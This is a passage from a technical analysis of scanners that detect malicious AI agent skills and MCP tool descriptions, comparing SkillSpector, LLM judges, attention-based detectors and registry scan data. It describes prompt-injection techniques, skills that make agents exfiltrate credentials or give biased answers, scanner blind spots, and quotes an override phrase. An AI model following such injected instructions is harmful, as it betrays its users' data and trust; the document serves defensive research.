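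Rules are more useful when the form of the text is suspicious. An instruction file can contain comments that a browser doesn't display, or zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The agent reads both, but a human reviewer may not see them. SkillSpector flags both, along with letters that look like other letters and characters that reverse the displayed order of text. Someone still needs to review each match, because developers leave harmless notes in comments, and Persian text and some emoji need zero-width characters.

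SkillSpector applies similar rules to MCP tools, searching each tool's metadata for hidden instructions and deceptive characters. It also checks the descriptions of the tool's parameters (the inputs it accepts) for injected commands, because the agent reads these descriptions to decide what information to send. As with skills, the rules may miss an order written in plain, polite language. NVIDIA also warns that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English and cannot analyse text in images.

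### Classifiers trained on prompt injections

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise new wordings of a familiar attack. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a small language model that estimates how likely a text is to be malicious. It mainly detects open attempts to override a model's instructions, and the upload step in the CSV summariser doesn't resemble one. It also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a scanner must split a long SKILL.md into pieces. This can separate a harmful instruction from the description that would show it to be out of place.

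DataSentinel, an academic detector from 2025, instead tests how a model reacts to the text. It tells the model to repeat a secret key and ignore whatever follows, then adds the text being checked. If the model fails to return the key, the text probably contained an instruction that distracted it. DataSentinel's developers trained the model to be easy to distract, which makes the test more sensitive. But the test detects instructions of any kind, so a harmless skill could fail it too.

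Both methods suit MCP tool descriptions somewhat better. A description is usually short enough to examine in one piece, and most of it should state facts about the tool. But some benign descriptions also contain instructions, such as to call a login tool first.

Training a classifier on skills should help it learn which instructions are normal. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a model that scores a skill's Markdown text, including SKILL.md, and sends high-scoring skills to human reviewers. Other tools are needed to detect behaviour that exists only in bundled code.

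Attackers upload many near-copies of the same skill, so such a classifier can score well by memorising copies in its training data if others appear in the test data. The benchmark used for SkillScreen groups its malicious skills into 4,575 families of similarly structured skills. One version of the test keeps each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, and another uses test skills from sources that are absent from the training data.

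### Using attention to find suspicious passages

As a language model processes each token, its attention weights record how much it draws on the others. Attention Tracker, an earlier detector of prompt injection, monitors the parts of a model that normally concentrate on the user's instruction. It reports an injection if their attention shifts to text that should only be data. The model is supposed to attend to a skill's instructions, so this shift is weak evidence of an attack. The attention study measured an AUC of 0.564 for Attention Tracker on skills, barely better than chance.

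The same researchers found a more modest use for attention, which is to choose the passages that an LLM judge should read. They reasoned that an injected command can work only if the agent attends to it, so the command should rank among the skill's most prominent passages even if it does not rank first. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, works in four steps:

1. A parser splits the skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items, code blocks and comments.
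2. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the skill with a prompt about how the agent should behave. The prompt tells the model not to judge whether the skill is malicious.
3. The detector scores each passage by the attention it receives and keeps the top five.
4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each of the five with some surrounding text and estimates the probability that it contains a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold.

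In the version that scanned live registries, the score of a passage *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ Aᵢ, summed over every token *i* in *s*

where Aᵢ is the average attention that token *i* receives from the closing part of the prompt, across the model's last four layers. Because the score is a sum, longer passages tend to rank higher. The laboratory results come from a version that first put the attention values on a common scale, so they do not measure exactly the same detector.

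The laboratory data contained 762 skills, 139 of them with injected instructions. The researchers reserved 141 skills for the final test, 21 of them malicious. With five passages kept per skill, the attention method and a simple count of suspicious keywords each kept the injected passage in 86% of the malicious skills. With ten passages, the attention method reached 95%, while the keyword count stayed at 86% because it cannot rank a passage that contains no keywords.

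The full detector caught 11 of the 21 malicious skills when the judge examined five passages and 10 when it examined every passage. Neither version flagged any of the 120 benign skills, but 120 skills are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 2% or 3%. The attention step kept the injected passage in 18 of the 21 malicious skills, so the judge must have read and cleared at least seven of the ten attacks that the five-passage version missed.

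The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, Skills.sh and ClawHub. For comparison, they had the same judge read each skill in full. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills, including some that only the full reading had caught. They classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive security tools and 27 as false alarms, and disagreed on the other 121.

The reported precision of 83% (131 of 158) excludes the security tools and the disputed skills. The confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all 359 skills. That share would be 70% if every disputed skill were malicious.

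Locate-and-Judge caught 109 of the 131 malicious skills (83%), while the full reading caught 81 (62%). These percentages overstate recall because they leave out malicious skills that both methods missed. There may be many of those, given the laboratory recall of 52%, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than either percentage. The gap was widest among the 82 skills that hid their attack behind a legitimate-looking function, of which Locate-and-Judge caught 68 and the full reading 37. The researchers suggest that pages of harmless documentation dilute the signal when a judge reads everything.

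Of the 22 malicious skills that only the full reading caught, 13 contained a short installation command that the parser had failed to separate from the surrounding text. The false alarms included test files with fake credentials and skills that warn users about malware. Nobody checked the skills that neither method flagged, so the exact false-positive rate is unknown. If the 359 were all the flagged skills, the rate would be at most about 0.3%.

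Locate-and-Judge sent the judge 660 tokens per skill instead of 1,878, a 2.84-fold reduction, and the estimated bill for the judge fell from $76 to $34. Both reductions are smaller than the "order-of-magnitude" cost reduction described in the abstract. Having the judge read each skill in full still cost less than a tenth of a cent per skill, so a registry using such a cheap judge could afford both methods. The saving would matter more with an expensive judge or with daily scans.

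The researchers leave payload attacks largely out of scope, and their scan read only the text of SKILL.md, so it could not find a backdoor in a separate script like the one in math-calculator. Much of what it caught was harmful commands written into SKILL.md. Among the 82 disguised skills, 35 mainly stole credentials and 34 installed malware, while only 2 had prompt injection as their main goal. The results therefore provide little evidence about skills that only change an agent's answers.

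The study did not test MCP tool descriptions. Selecting passages would probably add little for a single short description, but it might help with a server that offers dozens of tools.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge can apply the purpose-mismatch test directly. Its prompt includes instructions to identify what the skill claims to do and what it would make the agent do, then check whether the task requires those actions. The judge can recognise an unnecessary upload however the attacker words it, and it can write out its reasoning for a reviewer.

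Yang and colleagues describe two judges that work as agents, opening and searching a skill's files themselves. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard first gathers context about the skill, then compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the code, and finally reviews its own findings to remove false positives. Skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, including a check of whether the requested permissions fit the stated purpose.

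If an MCP tool's code is available, a judge can compare it with the tool's description. If the server runs elsewhere, the judge has only the description and the parameter list. It can still detect an instruction unrelated to the tool's function, but it cannot tell whether the server does what the description says. The server's operator may also change the description after the review.

Adding a judge to a scanner can make it less accurate. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the optional LLM analysis in Cisco's Skill Scanner, using the small model Qwen3:8B, false alarms rose from 33 to 40 of the 60 benign skills and recall fell from 91% to 85%. According to Yang and colleagues, Cisco's design lets the model add findings or raise their severity but never remove a finding from the static scan. That would explain the extra false alarms but not the lower recall, which may reflect different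 rules for turning findings into a verdict.

A detector's results also depend on the wording of its prompts. After Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompts to address the errors they had found, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved in eight of nine test settings.

### How SkillSpector scores a skill

SkillSpector combines several of these methods. Its static pass uses regexes, syntax trees, taint tracking and YARA rules, and looks up a skill's declared software packages in a public vulnerability database. It never runs the skill. An optional LLM pass then examines context and intent. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes this pass as comparing a skill's claims with what its code appears to do.

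According to Yang and colleagues, the LLM pass starts with three specialised analysers that look for problems such as prompt injection and mismatches between declared and actual behaviour. Another model call then reviews all the findings, including those from the static pass, and keeps only the ones it confirms with enough confidence.

SkillSpector turns the remaining findings into a score from 0 to 100. In NVIDIA's repository, a critical finding adds 50 points, a high-severity one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5, with a multiplier of 1.3 for executable scripts. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and above 50 means "do not install".

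The code's scoring is more complicated than the summary suggests. According to a tutorial on version 2.8.1 by the cloud provider GreenNode, SkillSpector multiplies the points for each finding by its confidence in that finding. A second match of the same rule counts for half, a third match for a quarter, and later matches for nothing. The 1.3 multiplier applies only to findings in executable files, so findings in SKILL.md are excluded.

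GreenNode's worked example is chef-assistant, a malicious skill that comes with SkillSpector for testing. Its cooking instructions include an order to add poison to every recipe, and its script collects secrets from environment variables and sends them to an outside address. The static pass alone produced this score:

| Finding | File | Points | Repeat weight | Confidence | Script multiplier | Contribution |
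|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful instruction | SKILL.md | 50 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 47.50 |
| Collection of secrets | helper.py | 25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 22.75 |
| Outside transmission, first match | helper.py | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 9.10 |
| Outside transmission, second match | helper.py | 10 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 5.20 |
| Outside transmission, third match | helper.py | 10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 1.95 |
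| No declared permissions | SKILL.md | 10 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 7.00 |
| Total | | | | | | 93.50 |

SkillSpector rounds this down to 93, which means "do not install". The three transmission findings all come from one line of code that matched three regexes. Switching on the LLM pass raised the number of findings from 6 to 18 and the score to 100, so this pass can add findings as well as remove them.

The scoring favours the detection of payload attacks. Two different high-severity findings in SKILL.md, such as a hidden instruction and a command to ignore safety rules, score at most 50 points together, which is still "caution". Two high-severity findings in a script can reach 65. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* notes that two such findings are enough for "do not install" in a skill with a Python script, but under the scoring GreenNode describes, the result also depends on confidence, and the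 pair would score only 45 at 70% confidence in each finding.

A benign skill can also score very high on static findings. For example, the script in research-lookup legitimately sends a key to the service that issued it. SkillSpector's rules rate sending credentials over the network as critical, collecting keys as high severity and sending data to an outside service as medium. If all three rules matched the script with full confidence, the total would be 110.5, which SkillSpector would cap at 100. The LLM pass would have to classify the transfer as legitimate.

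NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision with the LLM pass at about 87%, but the repository does not describe the test behind this figure. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) tested SkillSpector with five language models and measured an average precision of 63.3% and an average recall of 88.2%. The 87% figure looks especially unlikely for ClawHub. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub, so 87% precision would mean that about two in five skills there are malicious.

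A low score can also mean that the scan did not finish. When GreenNode scanned a clean test skill without access to a language model, SkillSpector returned a score of 0 and the recommendation "safe", even though three of its LLM analysers had failed. The report listed the failures in a separate section.

### Why an LLM judge is itself exposed

An LLM judge may follow instructions in the skill it is reviewing, a weakness that pattern rules do not have. The scanner's prompt includes an instruction to treat the skill as evidence, but the judge receives that prompt and the text of SKILL.md as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach the judge to follow only the scanner's prompt, but cannot guarantee that it will. An attacker can therefore try to influence the verdict through the same text that targets the agent. MCP tool descriptions create the same risk because they are also written for a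 language model.

NVIDIA includes protections against such manipulation in SkillSpector's prompt. When SkillSpector uses a coding agent on the user's computer as its judge, it also disables the agent's tools, so a misled judge cannot run commands or change files. It can still return the wrong verdict.

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the judge can override. SkillSpector's LLM pass can discard static findings, so a misled judge could remove a correct alarm. Cisco's design prevents this, but it also keeps the static scanner's false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, even without manipulation, models sometimes recognised a real threat and then dismissed it as harmless or outside their scope.

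## How often scanners agree on the same skills

If detectors are good at finding different kinds of attack, they should often flag different skills. ClawHub runs several scanners on every skill, and Koc and colleagues released the results in May 2026 as the dataset ClawHub Security Signals, which covers the latest public version of 67,453 skills. For any two scanners, at most about a tenth of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, although the researchers had expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills.

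The scanners' findings overlap little, and Koc and colleagues conclude that each scanner specialises in a different attack surface (a part of the skill where an attack could sit). But much of the low overlap follows from how many skills each scanner flags, so the evidence for specialisation is weaker than it first appears.

### Three scanners and one verdict

The dataset includes results from VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static analysis and SkillSpector. Koc and colleagues treat VirusTotal as a check for known malware and bad reputations. The static analysis searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns. Its most common findings are dangerous commands (1,428 skills), access to credentials in environment variables (1,298) and exposed secrets (1,219).

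Each skill also has a verdict from ClawScan, ClawHub's automated review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and smaller models produced the rest. ClawScan rated 41,743 skills clean (61.9%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) and 206 malicious (0.3%). A suspicious verdict means someone should review the skill before trusting it, perhaps because it has broad powers or its behaviour isn't clearly explained.

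Koc and colleagues count a scanner as positive if it rates a skill suspicious or malicious, and as not positive if its result is clean, missing, outdated or failed. SkillSpector can be positive on fairly weak evidence. For example, Koc and colleagues list the skill meme-risk-radar-skill as suspicious with a SkillSpector score of 26 out of 100, near the bottom of NVIDIA's "caution" range.

### Which scanners flagged the same skills

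| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31,853 | 47.22% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.33% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,043 | 4.51% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 2,818 | 4.18% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.70% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.19% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.17% |

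Just over half of the skills in the registry (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three.

The 81.9% mostly reflects SkillSpector, which produced 26,527 of the 29,153 single-scanner positives. By contrast, adding up the table's rows shows that at least one other scanner also flagged 65% of VirusTotal's positives and 82% of those from the static analysis. But most of this overlap was with SkillSpector, which flagged 48.7% of all skills and so would often match another scanner by chance.

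### Jaccard overlap and Cohen's kappa

The Jaccard overlap of two scanners is the number of skills that both flag, divided by the number that at least one of them flags:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the set of skills that one scanner flags, and B is the set that the other flags. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have no skills in common.

VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the static analysis flagged 4,434. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, 118 that only these two flagged and 468 that all three flagged. At least one of the two flagged 5,225 + 4,434 − 586 = 9,073 skills, so the overlap is 586 / 9,073 = 0.065.

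Jaccard overlap doesn't show whether two scanners agree more often than they would by chance. If VirusTotal and the static analysis had each flagged as many skills as they did but chosen them at random, they would have had about 343 in common. They actually had 1.7 times that many.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of skills that both scanners flag or neither flags. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share they would agree on if each flagged skills at random at the same rate as it actually does. Kappa is 0 if the scanners agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

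For VirusTotal and the static analysis, both flagged 586 skills and neither flagged 58,380, so

pₒ = (586 + 58,380) / 67,453 = 0.8742

VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of all skills and the static analysis flagged 6.57%, so

pₑ = (0.0775 × 0.0657) + (0.9225 × 0.9343) = 0.8670

κ = (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054

The two scanners gave the same answer for 87% of skills. Almost all of these were skills that neither flagged, and random flagging would have produced nearly as much agreement.

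### How flag rates limit agreement

SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal flagged 5,225. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, their Jaccard overlap would have been only 5,225 / 32,856 = 0.159. The table below compares the reported agreement with the highest possible given how many skills each scanner flagged. The chance figures and maximums are calculated from Koc and colleagues' counts and do not appear in their paper.

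| Pair | Both flagged | Expected by chance | Jaccard | Maximum Jaccard | Kappa | Maximum kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.065 | 0.849 | 0.054 | 0.912 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.094 | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.162 |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.104 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.138 |

Koc and colleagues call all three kappas "slight", a label that covers values up to 0.20 on a commonly used scale. The kappas for both pairs that include SkillSpector would have stayed in this range even if SkillSpector had flagged everything the other scanner flagged.

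SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analysis flagged, so their overlap is fairly close to its maximum. The static analysis flagged only 11% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged, because SkillSpector flagged many more skills overall.

*Context Matters* (2026) measured agreement in both directions for five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. Agreement was again low, so low agreement is not limited to ClawHub. It also often differed by direction, though some of that difference is inevitable whenever one scanner flags more skills than another.

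VirusTotal and the static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so a difference in flag rates cannot explain their low overlap of 0.065. This pair is the clearest evidence that scanners disagree, and it also counts against the explanation that they disagree because they examine different surfaces.

### Whether the scanners specialise by attack surface

Koc and colleagues place VirusTotal and the static analysis on the same "artifact layer", because both examine the files in a skill. They place SkillSpector partly on another layer, because it assesses the skill's instructions and the powers the skill gives the agent. If these layers explained the disagreement, VirusTotal and the static analysis would agree more than either does with SkillSpector.

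An odds ratio can test whether two scanners tend to flag the same skills, without the ceilings that limit Jaccard overlap and kappa. Among the skills that the static analysis flagged, SkillSpector flagged 3,511 and did not flag 923, odds of 3.8 to 1. Among the rest, it flagged 29,345 and did not flag 33,674, odds of 0.87 to 1. The ratio of the first odds to the second is 4.4, where 1 would mean no association.

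The same calculation gives 1.9 for VirusTotal paired with either the static analysis or SkillSpector. Koc and colleagues place VirusTotal and the static analysis on the same layer and SkillSpector on a different one, but VirusTotal is no more closely associated with the static analysis than with SkillSpector. The most closely associated pair is the static analysis and SkillSpector.

Similar methods may explain this agreement better than attack surfaces do. SkillSpector has a static pass with pattern rules for code and text. ClawHub's static analysis also examines text, and it reported prompt-injection instructions in 433 skills.

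VirusTotal's results may not come only from antivirus engines. VirusTotal flagged three of the 24 example skills that Koc and colleagues display with the dataset, but no antivirus engine detected anything in those three, and the released data for them include no bundled files. The ratings probably came from Code Insight, VirusTotal's language model for reading skills. Three examples are too few to show how common this is, but they don't fit the description of VirusTotal as a scanner for malware in bundled code.

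Two scanners can also have a low overlap without specialising in different attacks. Suppose that 200 of the 67,453 skills contain an attack, and that two scanners each catch all 200 but also wrongly flag 7% of the harmless skills at random. Each scanner would flag about 4,900 skills, and they would share about 530, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.057. That is close to the 0.065 for VirusTotal and the static analysis.

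Koc and colleagues state that the disagreement does not mean the scanners are deficient. Their overlap figures cannot show this, because false alarms could produce the same pattern.

### How positives relate to the verdict

Comparing the scanners' positives with ClawScan's verdicts gives better evidence for specialisation. Each percentage below is a share of the skills that received a given verdict.

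| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal positive | Static analysis positive | SkillSpector positive | No scanner positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged about an eighth of the suspicious skills but 150 of the malicious ones. The scanners' overall flag rates do not explain this reversal. If each scanner had flagged skills at random at its overall rate, SkillSpector would have flagged about 100 of the malicious skills and VirusTotal about 16.

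Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different kinds of evidence behind the two verdicts. In their view, most malicious verdicts rest on harmful code or the skill's origin, which VirusTotal and the registry's records are more likely to reveal. Suspicious verdicts more often concern broad powers and poor disclosure, which SkillSpector examines.

However, missing scans may explain some or all of SkillSpector's low figure. The 192 malicious skills on which it was not positive all have zero recorded issues. This is unusual, because SkillSpector often lists minor issues even for skills it rates clean, as it did for 8 of the 14 clean-rated skills among the dataset's 24 examples. In the copy of the paper on OpenClaw's website, Koc and colleagues write that the 192 have "no SkillSpector result at all". In another version, they write only that the 192 have no SkillSpector issues.

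SkillSpector has no clean or suspicious rating for 1,247 skills in the dataset, so all 192 could be among them. ClawHub may have blocked many of these skills before it added SkillSpector. If SkillSpector never scanned the 192, then it flagged all 14 malicious skills it did scan, with an average score of 82.4, and the 6.8% would not measure how well it detects malicious skills. The SkillSpector status of each skill in the full dataset should show whether it scanned the 192.

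The VirusTotal figure rests on firmer data, but with only 206 cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 79%. A bigger problem is that the agent behind ClawScan receives the output of all three scanners as context, according to OpenClaw's announcement. VirusTotal's results may have helped produce the malicious verdicts they appear to predict.

A verdict can depend heavily on the scanners. For instance, ClawScan gave clawddocs-zc, one of the dataset's example skills, a clean verdict with low confidence. According to ClawScan's summary, the skill was not available for direct verification and no malicious signal had been supplied. This case is probably unusual, since only 0.4% of all verdicts have low confidence.

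For 50 of the 206 malicious skills (24.3%), no scanner returned a positive result, so the scanners do not fully determine the verdict. Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to the skills' origins, metadata and moderation history. Some may also reflect registry policy, as with the ban on browse. Judging the three scanners by how many malicious verdicts they match therefore penalises them for some skills that no scan for harmful code could have caught.

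The scanners also don't often flag the same malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 and the static analysis flagged 26. Together they flagged 154 different skills, or 74.8% of the malicious ones, so the static analysis added just four to those VirusTotal had flagged. Koc and colleagues describe these 154 skills as "the region where scanners corroborate one another", but both scanners must have flagged only 22 of them.

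A VirusTotal positive is also much weaker evidence of malice than one might infer from the 72.8%. ClawScan rated 150 of VirusTotal's 5,225 positives malicious (2.9%), 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. That 2.9% is still more than nine times the 0.3% rate of malicious verdicts in the whole registry. Koc and colleagues give the example of agent-tinman, which VirusTotal flagged and which contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions". ClawScan rated it suspicious pending human review.

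SkillSpector warned about data exfiltration, the transfer of data to outsiders, in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues write that these warnings are slightly more common among clean skills, but that is true only of the raw counts (1,196 against 996), because the dataset contains many more clean skills. The gap is much wider for warnings about dangerous code execution, which appeared in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones. So one of the SkillSpector warnings most clearly linked to a suspicious verdict is about code execution, which, according to the specialisation account, other scanners mainly cover.

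The reversal by verdict is still better evidence for specialisation than the low overlap, because flag rates alone cannot produce it. It supports the fairly narrow claim that VirusTotal's positives are concentrated among the skills ClawScan rates malicious, while SkillSpector's are common among those ClawScan rates suspicious. Whether SkillSpector overlooks malicious skills remains unknown.

### What human reviewers found

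Koc and colleagues call ClawScan's verdicts a "silver standard", meaning useful automated labels that people have not checked. They report that humans have verified some skills in the dataset as malicious, but they left those labels out of the first release. They propose a later version with a human-reviewed subset, focused on skills that scanners disagree about, but do not commit to it.

The authors also have an interest in how readers interpret the results. Two work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry supplied the data, and four work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. Their counts are easy to check because the dataset is public, so their affiliations matter more for the claim that the disagreement doesn't reflect badly on any scanner.

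Xiong and Zhang (2026) provide an independent check with human labels in *After the Party*. They collected ClawHub's listings on 22 June 2026 and found 61,990 skills with usable results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model scanner. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner alone flagged 15,874.

This scanner may be ClawScan rather than SkillSpector. It flagged just over a third of skills, which is closer to the 38% that ClawScan rated suspicious or malicious than to SkillSpector's 49%. If so, the human labels below test the registry's own verdicts.

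To check which flags were right, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files the scanners had examined. They found 276 skills whose current version fully matched an archive from March, and selected 180 of them. Two reviewers with experience in software security labelled each skill separately, without seeing the scanner results, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills should be flagged.

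The estimates below are weighted to represent all 276 skills. Xiong and Zhang report specificity, the share of acceptable skills that a scanner does not flag. The false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

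The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that called for human review, including privacy or financial risks, so these figures do not measure how well the scanners detect malice. VirusTotal's low recall partly results from this broad standard, since a malware scanner is not designed to find every privacy problem.

The results suggest that scanner errors contribute to the disagreement. The reviewers judged that about half of the skills VirusTotal flagged did not need review. They also judged that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged did need it, so all the scanners missed some of the same skills, in addition to those that only some scanners missed.

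The sample is too small and selective to give error rates for the whole registry. It includes only skills whose files had not changed since March, and the 95% intervals are wide, such as 57% to 92% for the static analysis's precision.

Xiong and Zhang argue that weak overlap between scanners does not show that they complement one another. Two scanners are complementary only if each correctly flags skills that the other misses. A count of the skills that only one of them flagged includes these correct detections, but it also includes false alarms.

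## Which attacks each detector catches in a controlled test

A benchmark of labelled skills can show how many attacks a scanner misses, which registry data cannot. Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench, a benchmark of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, in June 2026 and used it to compare about 20 detection tools.

### What the benchmark contains

Each malicious skill has three labels: the type of attack (payload, language-based or mixed), the harmful behaviour, and the placement of the attack within the skill. Nine of the 15 behaviours harm the user's computer or data, such as credential theft and ransomware, and any type of attack can carry them. The other six change what the agent does or says, for example by giving it a new role, and occur only in language-based attacks. Payload attacks have four possible placements, and the other two types have three each, so the number of combinations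 is

(9 × 4) + (15 × 3) + (9 × 3) = 108

Real attacks cover few of these combinations. Guo and colleagues therefore had a language model generate 3,214 of the malicious skills by adding known attack patterns to legitimate skills. They included a generated skill in the benchmark only after a sandbox run confirmed the attack. These skills comprise 1,346 payload attacks, 1,300 language-based attacks and 568 mixed attacks, with at least one skill for every combination.

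Another 703 malicious skills come from the wild, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners. Two researchers confirmed that the skills from the wild were malicious by reading their code and instructions, without running them.

### Recall and false alarms

The table shows results for five scanners, one of them in two modes. The full mode of Skill Scanner, from the software-monitoring company Sentry, combines rules with a language model. Snyk Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, relies on static rules, according to Guo and colleagues.

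| Scanner | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with LLM | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the gap between the top three and the bottom three to the evidence each tool uses. The language models in the top three read instructions and scripts together, while rules and signatures need a concrete sign of attack. But the language models also raise more false alarms.

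Rules can also reach high recall if they are loose enough. skillscan-security, which scores combinations of keywords, caught 84% of the malicious skills but flagged 64% of the benign ones.

In Guo and colleagues' test, adding GPT-5.4-mini to Cisco's scanner raised recall by 57 percentage points and nearly quadrupled the false alarms. Recall fell slightly when Truong-Le and colleagues added a language model, perhaps because they used the small model Qwen3:8B.

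The top three scanners also didn't all run on the same model, which complicates comparing them. AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-5.4-mini as well, but Sentry's scanner ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of Sentry's lead may come from the model rather than the scanner's design.

Sentry's false alarms would be a serious problem on a registry. If 1% of skills were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4 in every 100 skills that Sentry's scanner flagged would be malicious, and about 5 in every 100 that AI-Infra-Guard flagged.

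### Recall by type of attack

Guo and colleagues report recall by type of attack for four of the configurations:

| Scanner | Payload | Language-based | Mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, with LLM | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, static | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

These figures appear to cover only the generated skills. Most of the wild skills are labelled as payload attacks, and AI-Infra-Guard missed about a quarter of the wild skills, so its payload recall would be below 99.2% if they were included.

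All four configurations did worst on language-based attacks. AI-Infra-Guard missed fewer than 1 in 100 payload attacks but about a quarter of the language-based ones.

AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's LLM mode both did worst on content manipulation, in which a skill makes the agent give biased or false answers. They caught 35.8% and 32.1% of these attacks, respectively. Catching them requires determining whether each instruction serves the advertised task. Sentry's scanner caught more than 91% of the attacks for every behaviour, which suggests that a language model can do this, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the benign skills.

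Mixed attacks were easier to catch than their definition suggests. Cisco's static scanner caught 72.0% of them but 46.9% of payload attacks. Guo and colleagues explain that a mixed attack eventually exposes executable code or a chain of downloads. Cisco's rules had their highest catch rate, 77.3%, when the instructions had the agent download a file that a script then ran. The benchmark therefore provides less evidence about mixed attacks whose separate steps are all ordinary, such as saving and loading a settings file.

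### Tools borrowed from other fields

Guo and colleagues also tested 11 tools that were not designed for skills. Five look for malicious software packages, and six protect language models from harmful or manipulative text. The table shows six of the 11.

| Tool | Original purpose | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GuardDog | Malicious software packages | 15.4% | 1.2% |
| OSSGadget | Analysis of open-source packages | 97.3% | 89.7% |
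| Llama Guard 3 | Harmful content | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt injection | 26.2% | 31.4% |
| DataSentinel | Prompt injection | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Attention Tracker | Prompt injection | 100.0% | 100.0% |

GuardDog, from the software company Datadog, applies rules to packages from PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. The scripts in the generated language-based attacks are harmless, so GuardDog has nothing to find in them. This explains only part of its low recall, because it would have missed about two-thirds of the generated payload and mixed attacks even if every skill it caught had been one of them.

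One likely reason is that a malicious package usually runs its code when a user installs or imports it, while a skill's code runs when the agent performs a task. Rules written for suspicious installation code would therefore match little. Also, some of the harmful code is in SKILL.md rather than in a program file.

Llama Guard 3 fails for a different reason. Meta trained it to recognise conversations about harmful subjects, such as violent crime. An instruction to upload a configuration file reads like ordinary technical documentation and fits none of those subjects well. Guo and colleagues also note that such tools miss attacks that give the agent practical steps instead of openly trying to override its rules.

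Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the benchmark, so its verdicts can't be used to tell malicious skills from benign ones. The shift of attention that it treats as a sign of injection also occurs with benign skills. Guo and colleagues gave the tool each skill's instructions and scripts as one long input, which may have added to the false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the AUC of 0.564 in the earlier attention study suggests that no threshold would separate malicious from benign skills well.

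DataSentinel has a similar problem because it reacts to instructions of any kind. Prompt Guard 2 did worse than random guessing because it flagged a larger share of benign skills than of malicious ones.

### How the mix of attacks changes the ranking

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in the benchmark but 87.9% of the 703 from the wild. The difference depends on how common each behaviour is in the test set:

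overall recall = Σ (share of behaviour *b* in the test set × recall on *b*)

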